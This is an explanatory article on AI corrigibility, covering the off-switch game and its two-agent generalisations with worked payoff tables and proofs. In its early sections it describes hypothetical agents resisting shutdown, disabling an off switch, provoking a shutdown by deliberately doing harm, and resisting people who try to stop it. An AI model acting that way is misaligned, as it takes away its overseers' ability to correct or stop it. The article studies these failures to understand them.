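# Corrigibility as a game between several AI agents that can each ask a human for supervision

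## What is a corrigible agent, and why would it ask before acting?

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence, corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let a human correct it, redirect it or switch it off. An agent is any system that picks actions to pursue a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a trading program or a language model with access to a company's servers. Many machines are easy to switch off because they can do nothing to prevent it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which does not represent the possibility that humans could shut it down and has no means of stopping them. Corrigibility is harder to ensure once a system can choose whether to consult a human before it acts, because its behaviour then depends on what it expects to gain or lose by consulting.

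Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out that gain. In the best-known model, which has one agent and one human, an agent that is unsure what the human wants does better by asking than by acting alone, provided the human chooses well enough. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) and *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extended the model to two agents that share one human supervisor. Both extensions build on the one-agent result, and how they differ from it is hard to follow without knowing why that result holds.

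### Where the idea came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, introduced the term to the field. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a short announcement from October 2014, presented corrigibility as a new problem area. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) presented the paper itself, *Corrigibility*, at a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January. They started from agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Such an agent will usually reach higher numbers if it keeps running and keeps its present rule, so a shutdown or a rewrite of its goals counts as a loss by its own measure. They argued that this holds even when the agent is clever enough to see that its programmers meant to give it some other goal.

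Their definition of a corrigible agent has four parts:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' power to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

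Other writers use narrower notions. Thornley's "shutdownable" agent only has to shut down when people want it to, and *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a variant called "shutdown instructability". The games that follow are narrower still, because they model only the agent's decision whether to ask a human before acting. An agent that passes their test has therefore given some evidence that it meets the first part of the definition, but very little that it meets the other three.

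Soares and colleagues tried to write down a utility function that would make an agent behave well around a shutdown button. The function had to make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, give it no reason to prevent or cause a press, let it build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise leave it to pursue its ordinary goal. The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Depending on its size, that reward can give the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10, a shutdown is worth 2, and the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button. The agent expects a utility of 6. If some trick reduces the value of its ordinary work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 8.3, so it uses the trick. With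 a shutdown reward of 20, the incentive reverses and the agent gains by provoking a press, perhaps, as Soares and colleagues warned, by deliberately doing harm to alarm its programmers.

A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this simple case, but it leaves the agent indifferent, with no motive to resist the human or to want the human's opinion. The difficulty also extends beyond this example. Thornley proved theorems suggesting that agents patient enough to be useful will often accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

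Soares and colleagues doubted that making an agent unsure of its own utility function would be enough to make it corrigible. They imagined an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it has no doubt about the rule for deciding which is better. "The Off-Switch Game", which appeared less than two years later, returned to the idea of an uncertain agent with one change: the agent treats the human's decision to stop it as evidence about what is worth doing.

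### Games, equilibria and hidden payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves each can make, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. For example, two factory robots might each process either material A or material B. The numbers below are the value of the day's output, and both robots aim for a high value.

| | Robot 2 takes A | Robot 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
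| Robot 1 takes A | 3 | 4 |
| Robot 1 takes B | 1 | 2 |

If robot 2 takes A, robot 1 gets 3 from A and 1 from B, so A is its best reply. If robot 2 takes B, robot 1 gets 4 from A and 2 from B, so A is still best. A move that is best whatever the other player does is called a dominant move. Robot 2's dominant move is B, which gives it 4 instead of 3 in the top row and 2 instead of 1 in the bottom row.

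The two dominant moves meet in the top right cell. This cell is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only its own. Here the equilibrium is also the best cell in the table, but that isn't always so. In some equilibria, both players would prefer another outcome but can reach it only if they both change strategies.

Some games have no equilibrium in fixed moves. Suppose robot 1 gains whenever the two robots choose the same material and robot 2 gains whenever they choose differently. Whatever they choose, one of them would do better by switching. The robots can instead use mixed strategies, which choose among moves at random with fixed probabilities. If each robot picks A half the time and B half the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy, because A and B give it the same expected payoff. Once mixed strategies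 are allowed, every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium.

So far both robots know the table. In a Bayesian game, the players are unsure of some payoffs and assign probabilities to them. Dable-Heath and colleagues add a second table in which the values 4 and 1 are swapped, so the best arrangement is robot 1 on B and robot 2 on A. The robots think each table is equally likely. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, founded the theory of such games and solved them by adding a fictitious player, usually called Nature, who moves first. Here, Nature picks one of the two tables with equal probability, and the robots don't see which. Their uncertainty about the payoffs becomes uncertainty about a move already made, so the ordinary Nash equilibrium applies.

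Each robot now has to average over the two tables because it doesn't know which one Nature chose. If both take A, the output is worth 3 in either table. If they split, it is worth 4 or 1 with equal chance, or 2.5 on average. If both take B, it is worth 2. Taking A is now dominant for both robots, so they end up with 3. If they had known which table Nature chose, they would have made 4. They lose 1 by not knowing, and a supervisor who knew the table could prevent that loss.

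### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a minimal model in which an agent can learn about a human's preferences by giving up control. The agent is considering one action, which has a value U to the human. U can be positive or negative, and the agent has beliefs about it but does not know it. The agent can act without consulting the human. It can also ask, by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

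| | Human would allow | Human would switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | U | U |
| Agent asks | U | 0 |
| Agent switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each cell has one number because the agent and the human share the payoff. The agent's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is. The human's decision affects the payoff only in the middle row, and in the model, asking does not reduce the payoff.

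Suppose a program proposes to delete a folder of old files. The deletion is worth +1 if nobody needs them and −1 if somebody does, and the program assigns equal probability to the two cases. Deleting the folder is therefore worth 0 on average, the same as switching itself off. The program can also ask a perfectly rational human, someone who knows the value of the action and always chooses accordingly. The human allows the deletion if it is worth +1 and stops it if it is worth −1, which makes the result 0, so asking is worth 0.5 on average.

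Asking helps most when the agent thinks the action is equally likely to be good or bad, but it still helps when the agent leans one way. If the agent is 90% sure that the deletion is good, acting is worth 0.8 and asking is worth 0.9. The difference comes from the one case in ten in which the human catches a mistake. If q is the agent's probability that the action is good, the gain from asking over the next best option is the smaller of q and 1 − q. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. They compared this to a standard theorem of decision theory, which states that free information never has negative expected value, because someone who can ignore advice cannot, on average, lose by hearing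 it.

The agent gains from deferring because the human's decision depends on the action's value, U. Suppose instead that the off switch trips at random half the time, whatever the value of U. The agent that is 90% sure would get 0.4 by leaving the switch connected and 0.8 by disconnecting it and acting, so it would rather disconnect it. A purely random switch never gives an agent a positive reason to leave it connected. The agent in the off-switch game accepts the human's switch because a press gives it information about U, a reason it would lose if it believed the human pressed at random.

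An agent that is certain of an action's value also has no incentive to ask. If it is sure the action is worth +1, asking can get it at most the same +1, and it strictly prefers to act if there is any chance that the human will wrongly stop it. A machine that takes its goal as given is ordinarily in this position, so the result depends on the agent having doubt. The result also requires the human to be the agent's only source of further knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this condition alongside the two already discussed, real uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) adds, from later work, that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown.

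### A human who makes mistakes

A human supervisor is unlikely to be perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on how uncertain it is compared with how unreliable the human is.

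To make the comparison exact they used what is now commonly called a softmax human, whose errors become rarer as more is at stake. Such a human allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. As β approaches zero the human becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit the human tosses a coin. With β = 1, the human allows an action worth +0.1 only 52% of the time, one worth +1 73% of the time, and one worth +5 more than 99% of the time. The probabilities of stopping an equally harmful action are the same.

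In the example of the old files, a human with β = 1 makes the right decision 73% of the time. For an agent with no leaning, asking is now worth 0.23, less than half its value with a rational human but still more than zero. For the agent that is 90% sure, asking is worth 0.63 and acting 0.8, so it deletes the files without asking. For any q, the agent asks when the human is at least as likely to be right as it is, which here means when its confidence that the action is good lies between 27% and 73%. It acts without asking above that range and switches itself off below it.

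Real beliefs about value are seldom a choice between two numbers. The usual next step is a Gaussian belief, the bell curve, with mean μ for the value the agent expects and spread σ (the standard deviation) for how unsure it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the gain from asking then splits into two parts:

gain = σ² × (average slope of the human's approval) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

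The slope measures how fast the probability of approval rises as the action gets better, which is a rough gauge of the human's judgment. A correction is a decision that goes against the agent's own best guess. The second part is the loss the agent would expect if corrections came at random. The agent therefore has more reason to ask when it is uncertain and the human is discerning, and less when it has a strong prior opinion. Because the slope and the probability of a correction both depend on μ, σ and β, it is hard to see from the formula alone when asking is better, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary between asking and not asking.

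Agrawal and colleagues found it exactly. An agent with a Gaussian belief that faces a softmax human asks if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

The proof begins with a symmetry. An agent that expects +0.3 from an action gains as much from asking as one that expects −0.3, although without asking the first would act and the second would switch itself off. The proof therefore only needs to consider μ ≥ 0 and compare asking with acting. Asking differs from acting only when the human stops the action, and the agent then forgoes U, so the gain from asking is the average of −U / (e^(U/β) + 1) over the agent's belief.

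Next, we factor e^(−U/(2β)) out of the fraction and multiply it into the bell curve. Up to a positive constant, the product is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). The rest of the fraction has values at +x and −x that cancel, so its average is zero when the new centre is zero, that is, when μ = σ²/(2β). Acting is better if μ is larger than this, because the good outcomes outweigh the bad ones even after the shift, and asking is better if μ is smaller.

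The rule for two outcomes gives the same threshold and makes it easier to understand. We can group the possible values of the action into pairs, +x and −x. Under the agent's bell curve, the good value in a pair is e^(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the bad one. The softmax human is e^(x/β) times as likely to decide rightly as wrongly. The agent should ask if the human's odds are at least as good as its own, that is, if 1/β is at least 2μ/σ². Both odds rise with the stakes, x, but this condition compares only how fast they rise, so the answer is the same for every pair.

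When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5. The values on either side of it look like this:

| Expected value μ | Worth of acting | Worth of asking | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | ask |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | ask |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 | act |

Doubling the agent's spread raises the limit fourfold, to 2, while doubling the human's β instead halves it, to 0.25. An agent with μ = 0 asks however error-prone the human is, because any advice better than a coin toss helps an agent with no opinion. Close to the limit, at μ = 0.48, the agent prefers asking by only about a hundredth of a unit, so a small penalty for waiting would be enough to make it act without asking.

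In the formula, a larger σ means the agent is more uncertain and has a stronger incentive to ask, so an overconfident agent is hard to correct. But too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value for its user when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Raising the uncertainty beyond that point lowered the value, and the loss was sharper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

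The exact threshold also depends on the bell curve and the softmax rule, both chosen for convenience. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the agent's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics. It also describes the two assumptions as typically unrealistic. The comparison between the agent's doubt and the human's reliability still holds without them, but the figure of 0.5 does not.

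### What a second agent changes

A single agent can work out the value of asking from three numbers, μ, σ and β. When a second agent can also act, these numbers are no longer enough, because the second agent's choice changes the human's options. If the second agent has switched itself off, the human chooses between the first agent's action and no action, as before. If the second agent has already acted, the human can no longer choose neither action and can only decide whether to add the first agent's action to the second's. If both agents ask, the human chooses among four outcomes.

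An agent may be willing to leave the first of these decisions to a human but not the second. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which an agent with μ = 0.48, just inside the limit, would ask if the other agent were off. If the other agent acts, however, it expects −0.18 from asking and −0.10 from acting, so asking is worse than acting. Each agent must therefore predict what the other will do before it can work out what asking is worth.

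## How is a game with two agents and one human set up?

Dable-Heath and colleagues add asking the human to the payoff table as a third move, so that each agent can work out what asking is worth. The other two moves are the actions α and β. For the two factory robots, α means processing material A and β means processing material B. If an agent asks, the human picks α or β for it. The human can therefore redirect an agent, but can switch it off only if one of the two actions amounts to doing nothing.

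The agents move at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, and the human moves last. The payoffs are based on the assumption that a human who advises one agent already knows what the other has done.

### A human who follows a fixed rule

In a full three-player game, the human would plan around the agents' aims. She might commit to giving unhelpful answers whenever only one agent asks, to push the other into asking too. Dable-Heath and colleagues exclude such plans by assuming that the human plays a fixed strategy. They reason that a real supervisor is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world and will simply pick the best option offered. This assumption makes the human part of the agents' environment and leaves a game with two players.

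The human's strategy is fixed in that she always follows the same rule, but her answer depends on the payoffs and so gives the agents information. The assumption demands more of her than the reason for it suggests, because she must know which payoff table is the true one in every instance, even if she knows nothing about how the agents think.

The human's decision rule comes from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, which introduced the p-rational human, who takes the better of two options with probability p and the worse one otherwise. She is always right at p = 1, no better than chance at p = 1/2, and always wrong at p = 0. With two options, this covers every kind of error, because haste, confusion and inconsistent wishes all result in some probability of choosing the worse option. The softmax human is a special case in which p rises with the stakes. Dable-Heath and colleagues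 use the same p for all stakes.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* also models an erring human as a rational player. With probability p the human maximises the true payoff, and with probability 1 − p she is "anti-rational" and maximises its negative. Nature draws the human's type at the start, just as it draws the payoff table. With one agent this produces four cases, since the proposed action can be good or bad and the human rational or anti-rational. The agent wants the same thing as a rational human but is in a zero-sum game with an anti-rational one, where whatever one player gains the other loses.

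The p-rational model of the human is less general when both agents ask, because she then chooses among four outcomes. She picks the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the human is right 90% of the time. Asking together is then worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. If she always chose the second-best outcome when she made a mistake, it would be worth 3.9. The model's assumption about human error is therefore pessimistic specifically when both agents defer.

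### Shared aims and different beliefs

Each player has a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best, and players are aligned if their rankings match. For example, the human and agent 1 might be aligned with each other but not with agent 2, as when agent 1 defends a computer network that agent 2 is attacking. If all three rankings match, the game is a common-payoff game, in which each outcome gives all players the same payoff.

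Aligned agents can still work against each other if they know that they share an aim but disagree about what it is. Suppose robot 1 is sure that the true payoff table is the one in which robot 1 should take A and robot 2 should take B, while robot 2 is sure that it is the one with those roles reversed. A is each robot's dominant move under its own belief, so both take A and get 3, although the right split would give them 4 under either table. Dable-Heath and colleagues assume only that each player acts optimally given its own belief, which allows this kind of failure.

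### From a 2×2 table to a 3×3 table

The base game is the payoff table the agents would face if they could not ask the human for supervision. For a common-payoff game, Dable-Heath and colleagues list the table's four payoffs row by row, so the first robot table becomes (3,4,1,2).

Adding the move "ask" creates five new cells. If agent 1 takes α and agent 2 asks, the human chooses between the two outcomes in the top row, worth 3 and 4. A rational human picks 4 and an anti-rational one picks 3. If agent 1 asks and agent 2 takes α, the human chooses between the two outcomes in the first column. If both ask, she chooses among all four outcomes of the base game. In the table below, each new cell lists the maximum of the available outcomes, then the minimum.

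| | Agent 2 takes α | Agent 2 takes β | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes α | 3 | 4 | 4 or 3 |
| Agent 1 takes β | 1 | 2 | 2 or 1 |
| Agent 1 asks | 3 or 1 | 4 or 2 | 4 or 1 |

The agents don't know which kind of answer they will get, so they weight the maximum by p and the minimum by 1 − p. If both agents have the same p, the table below shows the averages, with the values for p = 0.9 after the equals sign.

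| | Agent 2 takes α | Agent 2 takes β | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes α | 3 | 4 | 3 + p = 3.9 |
| Agent 1 takes β | 1 | 2 | 1 + p = 1.9 |
| Agent 1 asks | 1 + 2p = 2.8 | 2 + 2p = 3.8 | 1 + 3p = 3.7 |

This is an ordinary game that the agents can solve for its Nash equilibria. Agent 1 gets 2(1 − p) more from playing α than from asking, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 gets 1 − p more from playing β than from asking, whatever agent 1 does. Both agents know the table, so the human can't teach them anything and can only introduce mistakes.

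Asking becomes attractive when the agents are unsure which base game they are in. They then work out the 3×3 table for each base game and average the results. The order of these steps matters. For example, if the two robot tables, (3,4,1,2) and (3,1,4,2), are equally likely, asking together is worth 1 + 3p in both, because each has a best outcome of 4 and a worst of 1. At p = 0.9, this is 3.7. If the agents averaged the base games first, they would get (3, 2.5, 2.5, 2), and even a perfect human choosing from that table could reach only 3. The extra value arises because the human knows which table Nature has picked before choosing.

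### Four subgames when the agents trust the human differently

The agents may disagree about the human's reliability. Dable-Heath and colleagues write p₁ for the probability that the first agent assigns to the human acting rationally in its favour, and p₂ for the second agent's equivalent. Each base game splits into four subgames, one for each combination of a good or bad answer for each agent.

| Answer for agent 1 | Answer for agent 2 | Probability | With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.6 |
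|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | maximum | p₁p₂ | 0.54 |
| maximum | minimum | p₁(1 − p₂) | 0.36 |
| minimum | maximum | (1 − p₁)p₂ | 0.06 |
| minimum | minimum | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.04 |

If the agents share one belief p, only the top and bottom rows remain, with probabilities p and 1 − p.

The two middle rows can't occur in a common-payoff game, where both agents get the same payoff from any outcome. If agent 1 takes α and agent 2 asks, for example, the second row gives agent 1 a payoff of 4 and agent 2 a payoff of 3. The averages are unaffected. Agent 1's expected payoff in that cell is 4 × (0.54 + 0.36) + 3 × (0.06 + 0.04) = 3.9, which is what p₁ alone would give, and agent 2's is 3.6, which depends only on p₂. Each agent can calculate its own expected payoffs using only its own belief about the human, but it must also know the other agent's payoffs to predict that agent's move.

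The problem remains when the agents' interests conflict. Suppose the human must choose between an outcome worth 2 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, and another worth 3 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. The subgame with a good answer for both takes the maximum for each agent separately, so it gives each agent 3, which no choice by the human could produce. The model therefore overstates how much a good supervisor can help two rivals. It also overstates the damage a bad one can do, since the last subgame takes the minimum for each agent and gives them 2 each. Results for conflicting agents are affected by this flaw. Agrawal and colleagues avoid it by giving every outcome one true payoff that all the agents receive.

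### When the game counts as corrigible

Dable-Heath and colleagues call a game corrigible when it has only one Nash equilibrium and, in that equilibrium, both agents ask the human for supervision. The term describes the game rather than an agent, so the same agent can be in a corrigible game with one partner and an incorrigible game with another.

The definition is strict enough to exclude an equilibrium in which each agent asks 95% of the time and acts on its own otherwise. It also excludes a game with one equilibrium in which both agents ask and another in which both act. Excluding such a game makes sense because the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Dable-Heath and colleagues remark that when there are several equilibria, the outcome is likely to depend on the system's starting conditions, its capacity to learn and the details of its implementation.

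The definition also excludes some games in which nothing goes wrong. With a perfectly rational human and the known table (3,4,1,2), agent 1 can take α or ask, and agent 2 can take β or ask. All four combinations are equilibria and yield 4, the best available output. The game still fails the definition because both agents asking is not the only equilibrium. Agrawal and colleagues' definition for groups allows such ties.

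No common-payoff game with a known table can meet this definition. Every entry in the 3×3 table is either a payoff from the base game or an average of such payoffs, so none can exceed the best base-game payoff. When the agents reach that payoff by acting, neither can gain by changing its move, so there is an equilibrium in which neither asks, however reliable the human is. Two aligned agents can therefore meet the definition only if they are uncertain about the payoffs, as was true for one agent facing a human who might err.

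### Back to one agent

A generalisation of the off-switch game should reduce to it when one agent is removed. Suppose robot 2 always chooses A. In the first table, robot 1 then gets 3 from A and 1 from B. Subtracting the value of B from all of robot 1's options leaves the differences between them unchanged. This makes A worth 2 and B worth 0, so B corresponds to the off switch. Asking gives the better of 2 and 0 with probability p and the worse otherwise, so its expected value is 2p. In the second table, the same subtraction makes A worth −1. Robot 1 therefore has an action of uncertain value U, an alternative worth 0 and the option of asking, which is the off-switch game.

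Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their agent a Gaussian belief about U and a softmax human. Dable-Heath and colleagues wanted to solve their games with Gambit, a software package for computing equilibria. A continuous belief gives Nature infinitely many moves, which causes problems for the software and means that an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist in general. Their appendix therefore replaces the belief and the human with two coin flips. The first lands on "good" with probability q, the probability that U is above zero under the agent's Gaussian belief. The second lands on "rational" with probability p, the softmax human's chance of deciding correctly, averaged over the same belief.

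If we score a good action +1 and a bad one −1, acting is worth 2q − 1 and asking is worth p + q − 1. The agent asks when p is at least as large as both q and 1 − q. This rule ignores how good or bad the action is, so its boundary may differ from the exact one, |μ| = σ²/(2β). Here μ is the value the agent expects, σ is the agent's uncertainty about it, and β is how prone the human is to error.

The boundary turns out to be the same. As before, we only need to consider μ ≥ 0 and can group the possible values into pairs, +x and −x. Let f be the agent's bell curve and h(x) the softmax human's chance of deciding correctly when x is at stake. For each pair, define

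D(x) = f(−x) h(x) − f(x) (1 − h(x)).

The first term covers cases where the human stops a bad action the agent would have taken, and the second covers cases where she stops a good one. Adding up D(x) over all positive x gives p − q, the advantage of asking in the coin-flip game. Adding up x · D(x) gives the advantage in the original game. The sums differ only in that the second gives more weight to larger stakes.

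D(x) is positive when the human's odds of being right exceed the agent's odds that the action is good. As in the original game, this holds for every pair when μ < σ²/(2β) and for none when μ is larger. Since D(x) has the same sign for every pair, changing the weights cannot change the sign of the total. The numbers below are for σ = β = 1.

| Expected value μ | Action is good, q | Human is right, p | Better move |
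|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | ask |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | either |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | act |

The coin-flip game has the same boundary as the original game, but the gain from asking is a different size. At μ = 1, the gain is 0.58 in the coin-flip game and 0.87 in the original.

### Does only the order of the payoffs matter?

Dable-Heath and colleagues justify the replacement by claiming more broadly that the position of the equilibrium depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. The calculation above supports this for a Gaussian belief combined with a softmax human, where every pair happens to point the same way, but the claim fails for most other beliefs.

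The program in the earlier example is 90% sure it can safely delete a folder of old files. A good deletion is still worth 1, but a wrong one is now worth −20, and the human decides correctly 80% of the time. Under the coin-flip rule, the program would delete without asking because 0.9 is greater than 0.8. But deleting is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, while asking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.32, so the program should ask. The order of the outcomes is the same as when a wrong deletion was worth −1, and only the size of the loss has changed.

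*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, one of the two papers that the model generalises, keeps the sizes. Among its five statistics are the average value of the action when it is good and its average value when it is bad. The other three are the probability that the action is good and the human's reliability in each of the two cases. Asking beats acting when

P(bad) × P(human right, if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human wrong, if good) × average gain.

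For the files, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18. (The theorem as printed has the human's chance of being right in one place where its proof correctly has her chance of being wrong.)

Whether robot 1 should act or ask the human depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. When robot 2 plays A and the two payoff tables are equally likely, robot 1's action is worth either +2 or −1. If the human is right 60% of the time, acting is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.4, so robot 1 should act. If the payoffs are instead +1 and −1, their order is the same, but acting is worth 0 and asking is worth 0.1, so robot 1 should ask.

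When players know the payoff table, an equilibrium in fixed moves depends only on which payoffs are larger, while mixed strategies also depend on their sizes, as the glossary entry *Ordinal Payoffs* explains. But the agents in this model solve an averaged table, and the order of its entries can change when the underlying payoffs change size, even if their ranking stays the same. If the 4 in both robot tables becomes a 10, each table ranks its outcomes as before, but the average value of splitting the materials rises from 2.5 to 5.5, while both taking A is still worth 3. Without the option to ask, A is no longer dominant, and the game now has two equilibria in fixed moves, one for each way of splitting the work. Using the numbers 1 to 4 as payoffs therefore assumes that each step up the ranking is worth the same amount. A designer whose worst outcome is far worse than the others would have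 to recompute the table with the actual losses.

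## When do both agents ask, and what changes if their interests conflict?

In the games that Dable-Heath and colleagues solved, two numbers determine the equilibrium: r, the probability the agents assign to the first of two possible base games, and p, the probability that the human chooses correctly. Both agents hold the same r and p. For each combination of r and p, the researchers computed the equilibrium of the averaged 3×3 table and plotted it as a coloured point. The combinations at which both agents ask form the corrigible region.

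The paper gives a diagram for each of two pairs of base games. In one pair the agents always want the same thing, and in the other they may turn out to be rivals. The diagrams come without formulas, but the tables are small enough to solve by hand. Solving them explains an odd feature of the rivals' diagram, where an agent sometimes asks less often as the human gets better.

### Two robots with the same aim

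The shared-aim pair consists of the two factory tables, (3,4,1,2) and (3,1,4,2). We can call them table AB, where the best arrangement is robot 1 on material A and robot 2 on material B, and table BA, where the best arrangement is the reverse. The robots give table AB probability r. With r = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the averaged table looks like this:

| | Robot 2 takes A | Robot 2 takes B | Robot 2 asks |
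|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes A | 3 | 2.5 | 3.35 |
| Robot 1 takes B | 2.5 | 2 | 2.85 |
| Robot 1 asks | 3.35 | 2.85 | 3.7 |

In every column, robot 1 gets 0.35 more from asking than from A and 0.85 more than from B. Asking is therefore a dominant move for robot 1 and, by symmetry, for robot 2, so both ask.

The general rule follows from what each robot stands to gain or lose. In table AB, robot 1 produces 2 more by taking A than by taking B, whatever robot 2 does. In table BA, it produces 1 less. Suppose robot 1 would take A if it could not ask. Asking then changes the result in only two cases. If table AB is true and the human errs, the robot loses 2, and if table BA is true and the human is right, it gains 1. Asking is better than A when

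(1 − r) × p × 1 > r × (1 − p) × 2, which simplifies to p > 2r/(1 + r).

For robot 2, the stakes are reversed. It produces 1 more by taking B instead of A in table AB, and 2 more by taking A instead of B in table BA, so it prefers asking to taking A when p > 2(1 − r)/(2 − r).

Each robot must also prefer asking to B, which requires p > (1 − r)/(1 + r) for robot 1 and p > r/(2 − r) for robot 2. These limits never exceed the larger of 2r/(1 + r) and 2(1 − r)/(2 − r), so both robots ask when p is greater than both of those values.

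| Belief in table AB, r | Robot 1 asks if p is above | Robot 2 asks if p is above | Both ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Robot 1 is most willing to ask the human at r = 1/3. A mistake in table AB lowers its payoff twice as much as one in table BA, so at that belief it is indifferent between A and B and will ask any human who is right more than half the time. Robot 2 is indifferent at r = 2/3. No belief makes both robots indifferent at once, so even in the most favourable case, both ask only if the human is right more than two thirds of the time. The corrigible region, where both robots ask, covers about 15% of all combinations of r and p.

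Outside the range where both robots ask, one may still ask. With r = 0.8 and p = 0.8, robot 2 asks and robot 1 takes A. This game doesn't meet the definition of corrigible, but the output is worth 3.56 on average, compared with 3.4 if both asked, because robot 1's own guess is better than the human's advice here.

Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest that a designer could consider how reliable the supervisor is and then program the robots with a belief that keeps them inside the corrigible region. In this example, that can reduce output. Suppose table AB is true 80% of the time and the human is right 70% of the time. Robots with the accurate belief r = 0.8 would produce 3.44, with robot 1 taking A and robot 2 asking. A designer who programmed them with r = 0.5 would get both to ask, but output would fall to 3.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their simulations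 when they made one agent more uncertain than the evidence warranted.

The shared belief is a simplification, which Agrawal and colleagues point to when they describe this game as a simpler special case of their own. We can easily drop it for these two tables, because each robot's limit depends only on its own r and p, so the formulas apply to each robot separately. If both have r = 0.8 but disagree about the human, robot 1 must think she is at least 89% reliable before it asks, while 67% is enough for robot 2.

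### Why the other robot's move doesn't matter here

Dable-Heath and colleagues attribute the simple result to a lack of strategic interaction, since each robot has a dominant move in each table. That reason isn't sufficient, because a robot can have a dominant move in every table and still have none in the average of the tables.

Each robot can treat its decision as a separate problem because the payoffs are evenly spaced. In a common-payoff game where both agents have a dominant move and the outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best and worst outcomes must lie in opposite corners of the payoff table. The payoffs are then additive: since 4 + 1 = 3 + 2, switching materials changes the output by the same amount whatever the other robot does.

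The independence disappears if we change the 4 in both tables back to 10, although each robot keeps its dominant move in each table. With r = 0.5 and p = 0.7, both robots asking is an equilibrium worth 7.3. Robot 1 taking A and robot 2 taking B is also an equilibrium, worth 5.5 on average. The output falls to 4.65 if only robot 1 switches to asking, and to 5.15 if only robot 2 does.

With the original payoffs, the same belief and the same human gave only one equilibrium, in which both robots ask. With the new payoffs, two robots with identical aims can be in an equilibrium where neither asks, although both would prefer to ask together. If Robot 1 doesn't ask, Robot 2 has a reason to ask only when the human is right more than 78% of the time.

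### Two agents that may be rivals

The other diagram uses a monotone game and a harmonic game. A monotone game, in the sense Dable-Heath and colleagues use, is one where each agent has a single best move regardless of what the other does. Theirs is the common-payoff table (4,3,2,1), in which both agents want to take A. The harmonic game gives the agents different payoffs, with agent 1's listed first:

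| | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes A | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Agent 1 takes B | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

If both agents start with A (top left), agent 1 gains by switching to B. Agent 2 then gains by switching to B, agent 1 by returning to A, and finally agent 2 by returning to A. Since one agent can always gain by switching, the game has no equilibrium in fixed moves. In its only equilibrium, agent 1 chooses A three quarters of the time, agent 2 chooses A half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5.

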